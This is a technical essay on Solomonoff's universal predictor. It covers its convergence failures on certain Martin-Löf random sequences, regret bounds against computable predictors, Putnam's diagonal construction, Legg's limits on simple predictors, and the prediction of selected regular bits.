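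The result changes if s has a short description. The class of semimeasures behind M includes one that runs a random program to produce a candidate for s and then tosses the data coin accordingly. By dominance, M's excess loss over n steps is at most

K(s₁…sₙ) + constant.

If s consists of the binary digits of π, M's total disadvantage relative to the informed forecaster is at most a constant plus the few bits needed to specify n. If s is the list of which programs halt, the law is uncomputable, but M's disadvantage over the first million steps is still at most about 20 bits plus a constant, because a 20-bit count of the programs that halt is enough to recover that part of the list. Compressibility matters in these examples because M has to learn s as part of the law. If the length of the shortest description of s₁…sₙ grows more slowly than n, M's average loss per step approaches the informed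 forecaster's, even if no program can print all of s.

### Random sequences on which M fails

Convergence with probability one permits exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. It would be natural for no Martin-Löf random sequence to be an exception, because M itself can define this kind of randomness. In Levin's version of the definition, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a law μ if there is a constant c such that

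M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ c × μ(x₁…xₙ) for every n.

A standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated that M converges on all such sequences. Hutter (2003) found a gap in the proof, which assumed that the ratio M/μ must approach a limit if it stays bounded. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*, he asked whether the result was true.

Hutter also showed that dominance alone could not repair the proof. A mixture of two coins, with biases 1/4 and 1/2, gives a counterexample. Some sequences with about 37% ones have probabilities under the two coins that stay within a fixed factor of each other. The mixture never gives such a sequence more than a constant times the probability that either coin gives it, so the sequence counts as random for both coins relative to the mixture. But the mixture cannot converge to both biases. The example left the original question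 open because such a sequence is not Martin-Löf random for any coin.

Hutter and Muchnik answered the question for some choices of M by constructing a sequence α bit by bit. The n-th bit is 0 if M gives the first n−1 bits followed by 0 a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. When the bit is 1, the extended string has probability less than 2^(−n), because the probabilities of the two possible extensions sum to at most 2^(−(n−1)). M therefore never gives the first n bits of α a probability above 2^(−n), which makes α Martin-Löf random for the fair coin.

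They then built a semimeasure ν that gives 2^(−n) to each string of n bits that comes before α in alphabetical order, and zero to strings after it. Whenever the next two bits of α are 01, ν predicts the 0 with certainty, because a 1 would lead to a string that comes after α. At these points ν also gives the string so far at least a quarter of the probability that M gives it. A mixture with weight 0.9 on ν and 0.1 on M is also universal, and it gives each of these zeros a probability of at least 69%. The pattern 01 occurs infinitely often in α, so the mixture's predictions do not converge to one half on α. Normalisation does not help, since it only raises the probability of these zeros.

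*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still left open the possibility that some other universal semimeasure converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Lattimore and Hutter ruled this out for unnormalised universal mixtures, and hence for every unnormalised M as defined here. For any such M, they proved two failures along the corresponding α. Infinitely often, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one by at least a fixed margin. The probability M gives to the actual next bit also does not converge to one half. If it did, some program could compress infinitely many beginnings of α by a fixed fraction, which is impossible for a Martin-Löf random sequence. These results do not settle whether some normalised M converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

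Both papers concern the fair coin. Saarinen's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extends some of their results to every computable law whose next-bit probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. For each such law, some universal M fails to converge on some sequence that is Martin-Löf random for that law. In addition, for each such law and every universal mixture M, there is a sequence random for the law on which M's probabilities for 0 and 1 do not both converge to the true ones. The second proof relies on M's missing probability, so it does not carry over to the normalised predictor.

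Saarinen asks whether the restriction on the law is necessary. Some restriction must be necessary, because the only sequence random with respect to a deterministic computable law is the one it generates, and M converges on that sequence.

Some predictors do converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik proved that a mixture over only the computable measures does so. They also constructed a lower semicomputable semimeasure W with the same property, but W is not universal, and its rate of convergence is unknown. According to *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025), a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure μ exactly when the next-bit predictions of all computable measures that start out sufficiently close to μ, in a suitable sense, converge to μ's predictions on that sequence.

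The sequences on which M fails are very unusual, even among incompressible ones. Anyone with a halting oracle could compute α. A sequence is 2-random if it passes every Martin-Löf test, including tests that use a halting oracle. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal M converges on all 2-random sequences. A fair coin produces a 2-random sequence with probability one.

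## The guarantee that holds on every sequence

Solomonoff's theorem averages over data drawn from a computable law. The step before the averaging needs no law at all. For every computable predictor ν and every string x,

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν).

This is the logarithm of the dominance inequality, as in the first step of the theorem's proof, but with any computable predictor ν in place of the true law. M's regret against ν therefore never exceeds K(ν) bits, up to a constant that depends on the machine. This holds for any x, whether it came from a computable law, an uncomputable one, or an opponent who chose every bit to make M predict badly.

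### A 500-bit forecaster over a million steps

Suppose a 500-bit forecasting program loses 600,000 bits on a sequence of a million bits. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the actual bits is 0.6598. M loses at most 600,500 bits, so its geometric mean is at least 0.6595. M may do far better than the program, since the bound limits only how much worse it can do.

Over the first 500 steps, the same bound guarantees almost nothing. The program might lose nothing there while M loses 500 bits, as much as a coin-guesser does. *Does Solomonoff always win?*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, restates the bound in terms of betting at even odds, where a computable rival can finish with more money than M only by a fixed factor. For the 500-bit program that factor is 2^500, a number with 151 digits. (The post also shows that no such bound holds when the score counts only right and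 wrong guesses.)

M's individual forecasts can fail to converge even when its total regret is small. On the sequence α that Hutter and Muchnik constructed, M's total loss never exceeds a coin-guesser's by more than a fixed number of bits, yet the forecasts of some versions of M do not converge to one half. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes predicting instead with the single computable measure that best explains the data so far, which makes the sum of squared errors finite along every Martin-Löf random sequence.

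### Hypotheses as methods of prediction

In the mailing-list discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) objected that M assumes a computable universe, which nobody has a reason to assume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, replied that M is meant to match any computable probability distribution that someone could put over the universe. If a person's reasoning is computable, M already includes it, even when it is about uncomputable things.

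The argument's first premise is that every systematic method of prediction people can use is computable. The second is the bound, which guarantees that M nearly matches each computable method on every sequence. So M does about as well as we could in log loss, even in an uncomputable world.

The first premise relies on the original Church–Turing thesis, that a machine can carry out any procedure a person can carry out by following rules. This thesis is about reasoners, unlike the physical Church–Turing thesis, which is about nature. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature need not share the computational limits of statisticians.

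On this reading, the members of M's mixture are forecasting methods, whereas in the convergence theorem each ν was a candidate for the true law of the world. Here ν could be a program that proves theorems about uncomputable objects and uses those theorems to compute probabilities for the next bit, without having to simulate the objects.

### The orb that emits Chaitin's constant

Suppose an orb in space emits the binary digits of Chaitin's constant Ω. This is the probability that a universal machine halts when its self-delimiting program consists of coin tosses, so each halting program p contributes 2^(−|p|) to it. (M is unnormalised in this example.)

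The first n digits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. We can run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts. Once the total reaches the number formed by the first n digits, it is short of Ω by less than 2^(−n). After that, no program of up to n bits can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total past Ω.

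The digits are Martin-Löf random, so neither M nor any computable predictor beats a coin-guesser on them by more than a fixed number of bits, however many digits the orb emits. An astronomer who correctly believes the orb emits Ω has no lasting advantage. She can check a few digits by calculation, but any method she has for forecasting the rest is itself a computable predictor.

M's forecasts for the digits of α are not guaranteed to approach one half, although people often say they do. The number α is itself Chaitin's constant for a suitable universal machine, and some versions of M fail to converge on it.

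M can, however, use earlier digits to predict other things. Suppose a second instrument reports, after the n-th digit, whether a given program of up to n bits halts. A forecasting program can work out each report from the digits so far, so it loses one bit per digit and nothing on the reports. M's total loss exceeds the forecasting program's by at most a fixed number of bits. This bound applies because the forecasting program defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, though it is not quite a computable predictor, since its calculation might never end if it were given false digits.

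*Polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, another LessWrong discussion, describes a thought experiment in which aliens sell us a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand digits of Ω. People check a few of the digits and come to trust the rest. One participant claimed that M would always give the next checked digit only a 50% chance of matching the sheet. I think this is a mistake, because the sheet is part of the data. A short program can predict that each checked digit will match the sheet, and M's total loss exceeds that program's loss by at most the program's length. Another participant suggested that M has no beliefs about the outside world, only about future observations. If so, M can forecast the checks without any belief about whether the aliens own a halting oracle.

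### Reichenbach's vindication and its descendants

Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but he argued that it succeeds if any method does. His rule was to estimate the long-run frequency by the frequency observed so far. These estimates converge to the long-run frequency whenever one exists, and no method can find one that doesn't exist.

Sterkenburg compares the argument for M with Reichenbach's, which he regards as unsuccessful in its original form. A familiar difficulty is that countless other rules converge to the same limit. For example, a rule that adds 100/n to the observed frequency after n observations makes absurd early forecasts but still converges. The bound on M is stronger than Reichenbach's result because it holds after every finite number of steps and against every computable method. Part of the difficulty remains, because every universal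 machine yields a predictor with a guarantee of the same form, and these predictors can differ greatly in their early forecasts.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed a modern version called meta-induction. Its user tracks how well the accessible prediction methods have done and combines them accordingly. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) apply this idea to M in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They want low regret against methods we could use, and accept losing to a clairvoyant method that we could never carry out.

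Ebtekar and colleagues also address the size of K(ν) by giving the universal machine access to information that is already available, which they call the vantage point. Suppose a weather program is 500 kilobytes, or four million bits. The ordinary bound allows M to lose about four million bits more than the program does. On a million bits of data that bound is useless, because even giving each bit a probability of one half loses only a million bits. But if the program is already stored on a disk that M's universal machine can read, a short instruction to run the file describes it, and the bound falls to perhaps a few hundred bits.

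Their main theorem bounds this predictor's regret by the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data, which is roughly the number of bits the code saves in describing the data. Irrelevant random numbers in a rival's code give it no advantage, but a rival whose code contains next year's sports results can beat this predictor by about as many bits as those results contain.

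### What the comparison leaves out

The bound allows M to predict badly whenever every computable method does. On the coin whose bias depends on a hidden random sequence, M falls ever further behind someone who knows that sequence. This is consistent with the bound, because no computable predictor is likely to do noticeably better than M. Schurz would answer that we have no access to a method that requires the hidden sequence. That seems right as a defence of M, but we would still need an assumption about the world to have a reason to expect good predictions.

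M also does not belong to the class of computable methods it is compared with. Sterkenburg takes this to defeat the claim that M is the best possible method, since M is not possible if only computable methods are. Widening the class to all lower semicomputable semimeasures would include M, but he doubts that this class is a natural account of what a forecaster can do.

A forecaster who approximates M must eventually stop and announce a probability. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument it fails on some computable sequence. If no program could make that decision, the forecaster needs an uncomputable ability.

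Abram Demski, who took part in the mailing-list discussion, replied to Yudkowsky that other uncomputable distributions also dominate M, so the argument does not single M out. Defenders can still treat M as an ideal to approximate, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe it as the formal optimum when computing power is unlimited. Sterkenburg answers that the advice to approximate M rules out no computable method, because one can always choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation of M.

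Computable predictors can have weaker guarantees of the same kind. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, considers primitive-recursive predictors, which are programs in which each loop's number of repetitions is set before the loop starts. They include the context-based rules used in some text compressors. Leshem constructs a computable probabilistic predictor whose regret per step against each of them, counted in wrong guesses, goes to zero on every sequence. For log loss, the mixture argument is enough to give a computable predictor with a guarantee against each of them. A program can list all primitive-recursive predictors, so their weighted mixture is computable, and its regret against each is at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's weight.

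### Reasoners who are not computable

Dai accepted that a computable person could not beat M by much, but asked what would happen if people added uncomputable physics to their own thinking. Someone with a halting oracle could predict the orb's digits perfectly. To find the next digit, they would ask whether the running total for Ω ever passes a certain number, which the oracle can answer because it amounts to asking whether a program halts. M still loses about one bit per digit, so its regret grows without limit.

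If the oracle's answers appear in M's data before the digits do, a program can read them and forecast the digits, and the bound applies again. A forecaster with a private oracle beats M because it has information that M lacks. Giving M's universal machine the same oracle also extends the bound to every method that uses that oracle. But Sterkenburg points out that the diagonal argument applies again at each higher level, so the improved M falls outside the class of methods it matches.

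A harder case is a brain that already depends on uncomputable physics. The first premise would then be false, and this might be difficult to find out. We think brains are computable in large part because we think physics is, so someone who doubts that physics is computable has less reason to think brains are.

Dai's other reply was that people can reason with probabilities they cannot calculate. Let BB(n) be the busy beaver number, the most steps that a halting machine with n states can take. BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. Consider a sequence of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, a player can take a sure payment of 2^(−100) or bet that the next symbol is a zero, which pays 1 if correct.

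A person can work out that the sure payment is better in all but the earliest rounds. M assigns a probability above 2^(−100) to a zero in any later round that is easy to specify from the earlier data, such as the one at twice the last busy beaver number. An agent betting on M's probabilities therefore keeps giving up the sure payment in such rounds, and Dai argues that its total disadvantage grows without limit. This does not contradict the bound, which applies only to log loss and to predictors whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Yudkowsky had asked for a more natural case than an environment designed against M. The busy beaver game has no adversary, but people rarely face decisions like it.

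### Does M overfit noise?

Every program that contributes to M(x) reproduces the past data exactly, including noise such as the random speckle in a camera's pictures. People usually look for a simple theory that fits only approximately, so M may seem certain to overfit.

A program that reproduces the data exactly can consist of a simple theory followed by a record of the noise. Other programs contain the same theory and the same past noise, but different future noise. Together, all these programs give the next bit the same probabilities as the theory does. *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a LessWrong post about the regret bound, calls the equivalence between exact programs and probabilistic laws the tricky part of the proof. An approximate theory belongs to M's mixture once it states how likely errors of different sizes are, and it then loses weight only according to its log loss.

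Suppose one theory of the camera takes 100 bits more to describe than another, and the shorter theory's errors are 5% larger. The shorter theory then needs about 0.07 more bits per measurement, so the longer one overtakes it after about 1,420 measurements. If the extra 100 bits only encoded noise in past data, they would save about 100 bits on that data and none on later data.

Some programs memorise the whole record and then forecast nonsense, such as zeros forever. For the coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten, storing the record takes about as many bits as the log loss of the coin's law on it. The program must also specify the length n at which the record ends, so its weight relative to the coin's law is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is less than 1/n. The next 1 eliminates a program that forecasts zeros forever. New programs of this kind fit the data at every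 step, but the regret bound limits the total extra loss they cause to the length of the coin law's description.

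## Sequences built to defeat a predictor

In 1963, Hilary Putnam gave a recipe for constructing a sequence that defeats a computable predictor. Each new bit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, given the bits so far, or 0 if both bits have a probability of one half. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and choose each bit this way.

*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) describes Putnam's target as Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal learning machine. Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually pick up every computable pattern. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no method can meet both requirements.

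### The construction against a counting rule

The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is a convenient example of a predictor to defeat. After k ones in n bits, it assigns probability (k + 1/2)/(n + 1) to the next bit being 1. The first six steps are as follows.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
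| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 3/8 | 1 | 3/8 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 5/12 | 1 | 5/12 |

The sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever. After an even number of bits the counts are equal, so the next bit is 0. After an odd number there is one extra 0, so the rule gives 1 the lower probability and the next bit is 1. Over the first 1,000 bits the rule's log loss is about 1,005 bits, slightly more than for a predictor that gives each bit probability 1/2, even though the pattern is simple.

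A predictor that looks for alternation would do better on this sequence, but the construction would produce a different one for it. The only requirement is that a program can run the predictor. (If a program can only approximate the probabilities, it may be unable to recognise an exact tie. It can instead allow a small error, say 1/8 at the first step and half as much at each later step. This changes the predictor's total log loss by less than one bit.)

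The predictor never assigns the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least n bits on the first n bits of its sequence. A program that carries out the construction predicts every bit with certainty and has no loss. M also learns the sequence. If the predictor has a 500-bit program, M's total loss is at most 500 bits plus a constant, however long the sequence runs. M therefore cannot be computable, because applying the construction to M would then produce a computable sequence that M failed to predict.

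Sterkenburg uses a similar construction to prove that no program can approximate even M's unnormalised next-bit predictions from below. If one could, a second program could use it to search for a run of ones after which M gives another 1 a probability above one half. Such a run exists because M's predictions converge on an endless sequence of ones. The second program writes that run followed by a 0, then keeps repeating these steps from where it left off. The resulting sequence is computable, so M's predictions should converge on it. But M gives each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below one half, which is a contradiction.

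Putnam's sequences also make a predictor badly calibrated. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance on each of a hundred days, we expect about seventy rainy days, but the sequence built against this forecaster has none. *Predictability and Randomness* (Schubert 2024), a technical report written in 1977, proves that a computable predictor can be optimal for a sequence only if its probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Optimal here means that no other computable predictor has an advantage over it in log loss that keeps growing at a noticeable rate.

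### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether a simple computable predictor could at least learn all simple sequences. Legg's predictors guess the next bit instead of giving probabilities, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

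A computable predictor can fail even in a highly compressible world. To generate a sequence that defeats it, a program needs only the predictor's own program and a short, fixed instruction to run it on the output so far and write the opposite of its guess. The sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's program is 10,000 bits long, for example, a program of little more than 10,000 bits can generate the first billion bits of the sequence, and the predictor guesses every one of them wrong.

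Simple predictors can still learn very complex sequences. For example, the rule "always guess 0" learns a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. But Legg proves that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least about n. Any predictor fails on some sequence that is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so if the predictor were much simpler than n, that sequence would be among those it is supposed to learn.

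This bound is nearly exact. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that write forever. A predictor that contains h can run all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have written enough bits to cover the data and the next bit. It then predicts the next bit written by a program whose output matches the data. Once the data are long enough, only the h programs that write forever can have written that much, and the predictor makes no more mistakes on any of their sequences. Without h, it could not determine when to stop waiting. Encoding h takes at most n + 1 bits, and marking where it ends takes about 2 log₂ n more. For n = 1,000, the whole predictor needs about 1,020 bits plus a constant.

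A single sequence can also defeat all short predictors. For every n, Legg constructs a computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although the sequence has a program only slightly longer than n bits. Legg starts with a combined predictor that follows whichever short predictor has made the fewest mistakes so far. Putnam's method then produces a sequence on which the combined predictor is always wrong. Each of its mistakes is also a mistake by the short predictor it is following. There are only finitely many short predictors, so even the lowest mistake count among them grows without limit, and every short predictor makes infinitely many mistakes.

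Such sequences take a very long time to compute. Legg shows that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program writes the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts with the first one that matches the data. Putnam's construction defeats this predictor too, but computing the 101st bit by running the predictor takes more than 10^60 steps.

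Legg shows that, beyond some level of complexity, no predictor can be proved from a given system of axioms to learn every sequence up to that level. If such a proof existed for a large n, a program could search all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The program would contain only the axioms, some fixed code and the number n, so its length would grow roughly as log₂ n. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of about n, and a program cannot print something much more complex than its own length. For large n, therefore, no such proof exists. (Legg assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the argument also needs them to prove only true statements of this kind.) Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for ordinary axioms and machines.

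We can still prove that such predictors exist. For n = 2,000, we could write out one candidate predictor for each possible value of h, and one of them would work. If Legg's estimate is right, we cannot prove from the axioms which one. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about weaker predictors, such as the one that learns every sequence computable within 2^n steps.

Legg concludes that no elegant computable theory of prediction exists, in contrast to Solomonoff's uncomputable one. This follows if a universal theory must eventually predict every simple sequence without error. The conclusion is less worrying if nature produces only sequences that a program can compute reasonably quickly, but that is a stronger assumption about the world than computability.

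### Neth's dilemma for approximations of M

Using M in practice requires a computable approximation, such as one that limits how long each program may run, and Putnam's construction defeats every computable approximation.

The philosopher Sven Neth turned this into a dilemma in 2023, which Sterkenburg summarises. Critics often object that M depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that the predictions of different versions converge with probability one as the data grow. Critics also object that nobody can compute M, and defenders reply that we can approximate it. But computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so the second reply undermines the first.

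For example, let D be the sequence that Putnam's construction produces against one approximation, and suppose a second approximation gives D a prior probability of 1/1,000. If the data follow D, the probability that the second approximation gives to the actual next bit approaches one, while the first never gives it more than one half. The second approximation gives this permanent disagreement a probability of at least 1/1,000, so its users cannot dismiss it as an event of probability zero.

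One possible reply is to restrict the approximations to mixtures over the same list of computable predictors, with only the positive weights differing. These mixtures all give probability zero to the same events, so by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, their predictions converge with probability one according to any of them. But if a sequence defeats one of the mixtures in Putnam's way, they all give it probability zero. Long-run agreement then depends on a shared assumption about the world that goes beyond computability.

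Another reply is that M represents our real beliefs and the approximation is a tool for calculating, just as an engineer can use 3.1416 without believing that π equals 3.1416. But the engineer can calculate π to any accuracy the work requires and know how large the remaining error is, and no program can do this for M. It is also unclear why M, rather than the approximation, would count as the real beliefs of someone who uses the approximation for every forecast and decision.

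A better reply may be to give up convergence and rely on regret. The regret bound for a computable mixture holds even on the sequence built against that mixture, and it does not require different mixtures to agree. But we still have to choose the list and weights. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to examine the assumptions built into a particular computable method than to present it as an approximation of M.

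### Turning the construction on M

Putnam's construction also defines a sequence for M, although no program can carry it out. Let β be the sequence in which each bit is the one with the lower probability under normalised M, given the earlier bits, or 0 if there is a tie.

M gives each bit of β a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). Unnormalised M gives them no more than that, since normalisation never lowers the probability of a string. The shortest program for these n bits contributes 2^(−K(β₁…βₙ)) to unnormalised M. Leaving constants aside, it follows that

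K(β₁…βₙ) ≥ n.

β is Martin-Löf random by the Levin–Schnorr theorem. Hutter and Muchnik give nearly the same sequence in a footnote, as an alternative to their sequence α. Their version uses unnormalised M and sets the next bit to 0 whenever M assigns 0 a probability of at most one half.

Dominance also limits how badly M can do. If the law of the fair coin takes 20 bits to describe, M gives the first n bits of β a probability of at least 2^(−20) × 2^(−n). Let the probability that M gives to the actual bit at step t be 1/2 − δₜ, where the shortfall δₜ is never negative. Multiplying these probabilities and dividing by 2^(−n) gives

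(1 − 2δ₁)(1 − 2δ₂)…(1 − 2δₙ) ≥ 2^(−20).

Each factor 1 − 2δₜ is at most e^(−2δₜ). Taking logarithms therefore gives

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9

for every n. The shortfalls have a finite sum, so they shrink to zero, and M's probabilities for both bits converge to one half. In the whole infinite sequence, M gives the actual bit a probability below 0.4 at most 62 times.

On α, by contrast, the forecasts of some versions of M do not converge to one half, because the rule for α limits only the probability of the whole string so far, while the rule for β limits each forecast separately. If M has already assigned the first n bits of α a probability much less than 2^(−n), the next bit can be one to which M assigns a high probability. M can therefore recover earlier losses on α, which it can never do on β.

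A halting oracle can compute M's probabilities to any accuracy, just as it can compute the digits of Ω, but it may be unable to decide whether a forecast is exactly one half or slightly above it. Computing β itself may therefore require a stronger oracle, one that decides halting for programs that use a halting oracle. With the shrinking tolerances used earlier for computable predictors, however, a halting oracle can compute a similar sequence whose first n bits have probability less than twice 2^(−n) under M. That sequence is also Martin-Löf random, and M's shortfalls on it also have a finite sum.

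### Log loss against right-or-wrong scoring

M's total log loss on the first million bits of β is between 1,000,000 and 1,000,020 bits, assuming as before that the fair coin takes 20 bits to describe. A predictor that gives each bit probability 1/2 loses exactly 1,000,000 bits. No other simple predictor can do noticeably better, because β is Martin-Löf random.

The result is very different if M must predict the next bit and is scored only on whether it is right. If M predicts the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, and predicts 1 when the two are equal, every prediction is wrong.

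Any fixed computable guesser, even one that always guesses 0, is right about half the time on β. Any such guesser can be turned into a forecaster that counts its past successes and uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule to estimate the probability that its next guess will be right. If the guesser were right on 55% of the bits, this forecaster would beat a coin-guesser by an amount that grew with every step. By the regret bound, M would then beat the coin-guesser too, which it never does on β. If the forecaster takes 100 bits to describe, its guesser must be right on between 49.3% and 50.7% of the first million bits.

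The next table compares β with the alternating sequence that defeats the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, over a million bits each. The rule, like M, predicts 1 when its probabilities are equal. The rivals are limited to simple computable predictors because a program containing the million bits could predict them.

| | 0101…, built against the counting rule | β, built against M |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss of the defeated predictor | about 1,000,010 bits | 1,000,000 to 1,000,020 bits |
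| Its correct guesses | none | none |
| Log loss of the best simple rival | close to zero | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Correct guesses of the best simple rival | all | about half |

Both predictors guess wrong every time, but only the counting rule misses a pattern that a simple computable rival could have used. M's forecasts on β are nearly the same as a fair coin's. The trouble comes from converting them into definite guesses. A forecast of 50.001% for a 1 and a forecast of 49.999% have almost the same log loss, but they lead to opposite guesses. The sequence exploits this jump at every step. (An environment can do something similar to an agent by rewarding whichever action the agent does not choose.)

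M can avoid this by randomising its guess. If it guesses 1 with the probability it assigns to the next bit being 1, it is right at step t with probability 1/2 − δₜ. The shortfalls δₜ add up to at most 6.9, so M's expected number of correct guesses in n steps is at least n/2 − 6.9. However large n is, this is less than seven below the expected number from tossing a fair coin. The bound requires that the sequence not react to the outcomes of the random guesses, because an opponent who saw each guess before choosing the bit could make every guess wrong.

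Legg points out that randomising does not help a computable predictor, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and output the less likely bit each time. The predictor is then right about half the time at best, on a sequence that another program predicts perfectly. But randomising does fix M's score on β, because no simple computable guesser is right more than half the time there.

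Guessing in proportion to M's probabilities loses accuracy on other data. On a coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten, it is right about 82% of the time, compared with 90% for always guessing 1. The theory of prediction with expert advice provides a method whose errors can be bounded on every sequence. The method keeps a weighted list of all computable guessers, draws one at random at each step with probability proportional to its current weight, and uses its guess. It then reduces the weight of every guesser that was wrong by a small percentage. Over a million steps, with a reduction of about 2.3%, its expected number of wrong guesses exceeds that of any guesser with an initial weight of 2^(−100) by at most about 5,900, or 0.6% of the steps. The method works because a small change in the weights only slightly changes the probability of guessing 1, whereas it could switch a definite guess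 from one bit to the other. The method is no more computable than M, since no program can list all the computable guessers.

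## Regular parts inside patternless data

In some sequences, the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. If an uncomputable process or an opponent chooses the odd bits, there may be no computable law that generates the sequence, and the convergence theorem does not apply. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that any child would soon predict the even bits, and they ask whether M does too.

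In some cases, the regret bound limits M's loss on the regular bits. For example, a law that makes each odd bit a fair coin toss and each even bit a copy of the bit before it might take 50 bits to describe. On a million odd bits and their copies, this law loses a million bits, so M loses at most 1,000,050. If an opponent always chooses the odd bit to which M gives the lower probability, M loses at least a million bits on the odd bits alone. That leaves at most 50 bits of loss for all the copies, so M gives the correct copy a probability below one half at most 50 times. If the odd bits are coin tosses, M loses at most 50 bits on the copies on average.

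The case is harder when M can partly predict the odd bits. If M saves 1,000 bits on them, the bound allows it to lose 1,050 bits on the copies. We could rule this out if M's mixture contained a hybrid that uses M's forecasts for the odd bits and predicts each copy with certainty, because M's regret against that hybrid is exactly its loss on the copies. But no program can approximate M's forecasts from below, so we cannot assume that the mixture contains the hybrid.

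### Why M learns the copies

Lattimore and colleagues consider a computable rule that, after any string, either predicts the next bit or abstains. They show that if the rule is never wrong on a sequence and predicts infinitely many of its bits, M's probability for those bits converges to one, whatever the other bits are.

The proof looks at programs whose output breaks the rule. Such an output has a first wrong bit, and a program can detect it. We can therefore make the program stop right after that bit, which turns it into a self-delimiting program. It follows that M gives a string that ends in its first wrong bit a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of that string. Correcting the last bit changes the complexity by at most a constant. M's error, meaning the probability it gives to the wrong bit, is therefore at most a constant times

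2^(−K(x)) / M(x),

where x is the data up to and including the correct bit and M(x) is unnormalised. Roughly, this ratio compares the chance that a random program prints x and stops with the chance that its output merely begins with x.

Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that the ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence, which completes the argument. The ratio does not tend to zero for every family of increasingly long strings. Andreev and Kumok point out in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014), where KM(x) means −log₂ M(x), that it stays above a fixed constant for strings of n zeros followed by a 1. This doesn't contradict the 2010 result, because no infinite sequence begins with more than one of these strings.

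The rule has to either predict or abstain only on the beginnings of the actual sequence. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for a rule that runs forever instead of abstaining. Such a rule could predict every 1 in the sequence that marks halting programs with a 1, by running each program and predicting 1 if it halts. No rule that always either predicts or abstains could do this, since it would solve the halting problem.

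### How missing probability spoils the forecast

Without normalisation, M can fail even on the repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues first build a string z after which M gives almost no probability to either bit. They fix a number n and approximate M from below. Whenever one of the string's two continuations reaches a probability above 2^(−n), they append the other bit. Each extension leaves behind a branch with probability above 2^(−n), so the string stops growing after fewer than 2^n extensions.

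M then assigns the two continuations of z a total probability of at most 2^(1−n). But z itself is fairly probable, with M(z) at least about 2^(−K(n)), because a program that contains n can carry out the construction and print z. So for n = 100, the conditional probabilities of 0 and 1 after z add up to at most 2^(−85), up to a constant factor. Nearly all of M(z) comes from programs that print z and nothing more.

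Joining such strings, each with a large enough n, gives an infinite sequence on which this happens again and again. If we write every bit of that sequence twice, we can convert a program that prints an initial part of the original sequence and then stalls into one that prints the doubled version and stalls just before the last copy. A fixed share of the missing probability therefore occurs exactly where the next bit should be a copy, so the unnormalised probability of the correct copy does not converge to one.

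Unnormalised M assigns some probability to the data ending, a possibility that normalisation removes. Even without normalisation, M does not come to predict the wrong bit here, and the probability it gives the correct copy never falls below some fixed positive number.

### How fast the errors shrink

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) returned to the problem in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* because the 2011 proof relies on the theorem of Lempp and colleagues, which is cited as a private communication. They could not find a public version of the theorem. The 2011 proof also gave no rate of convergence.

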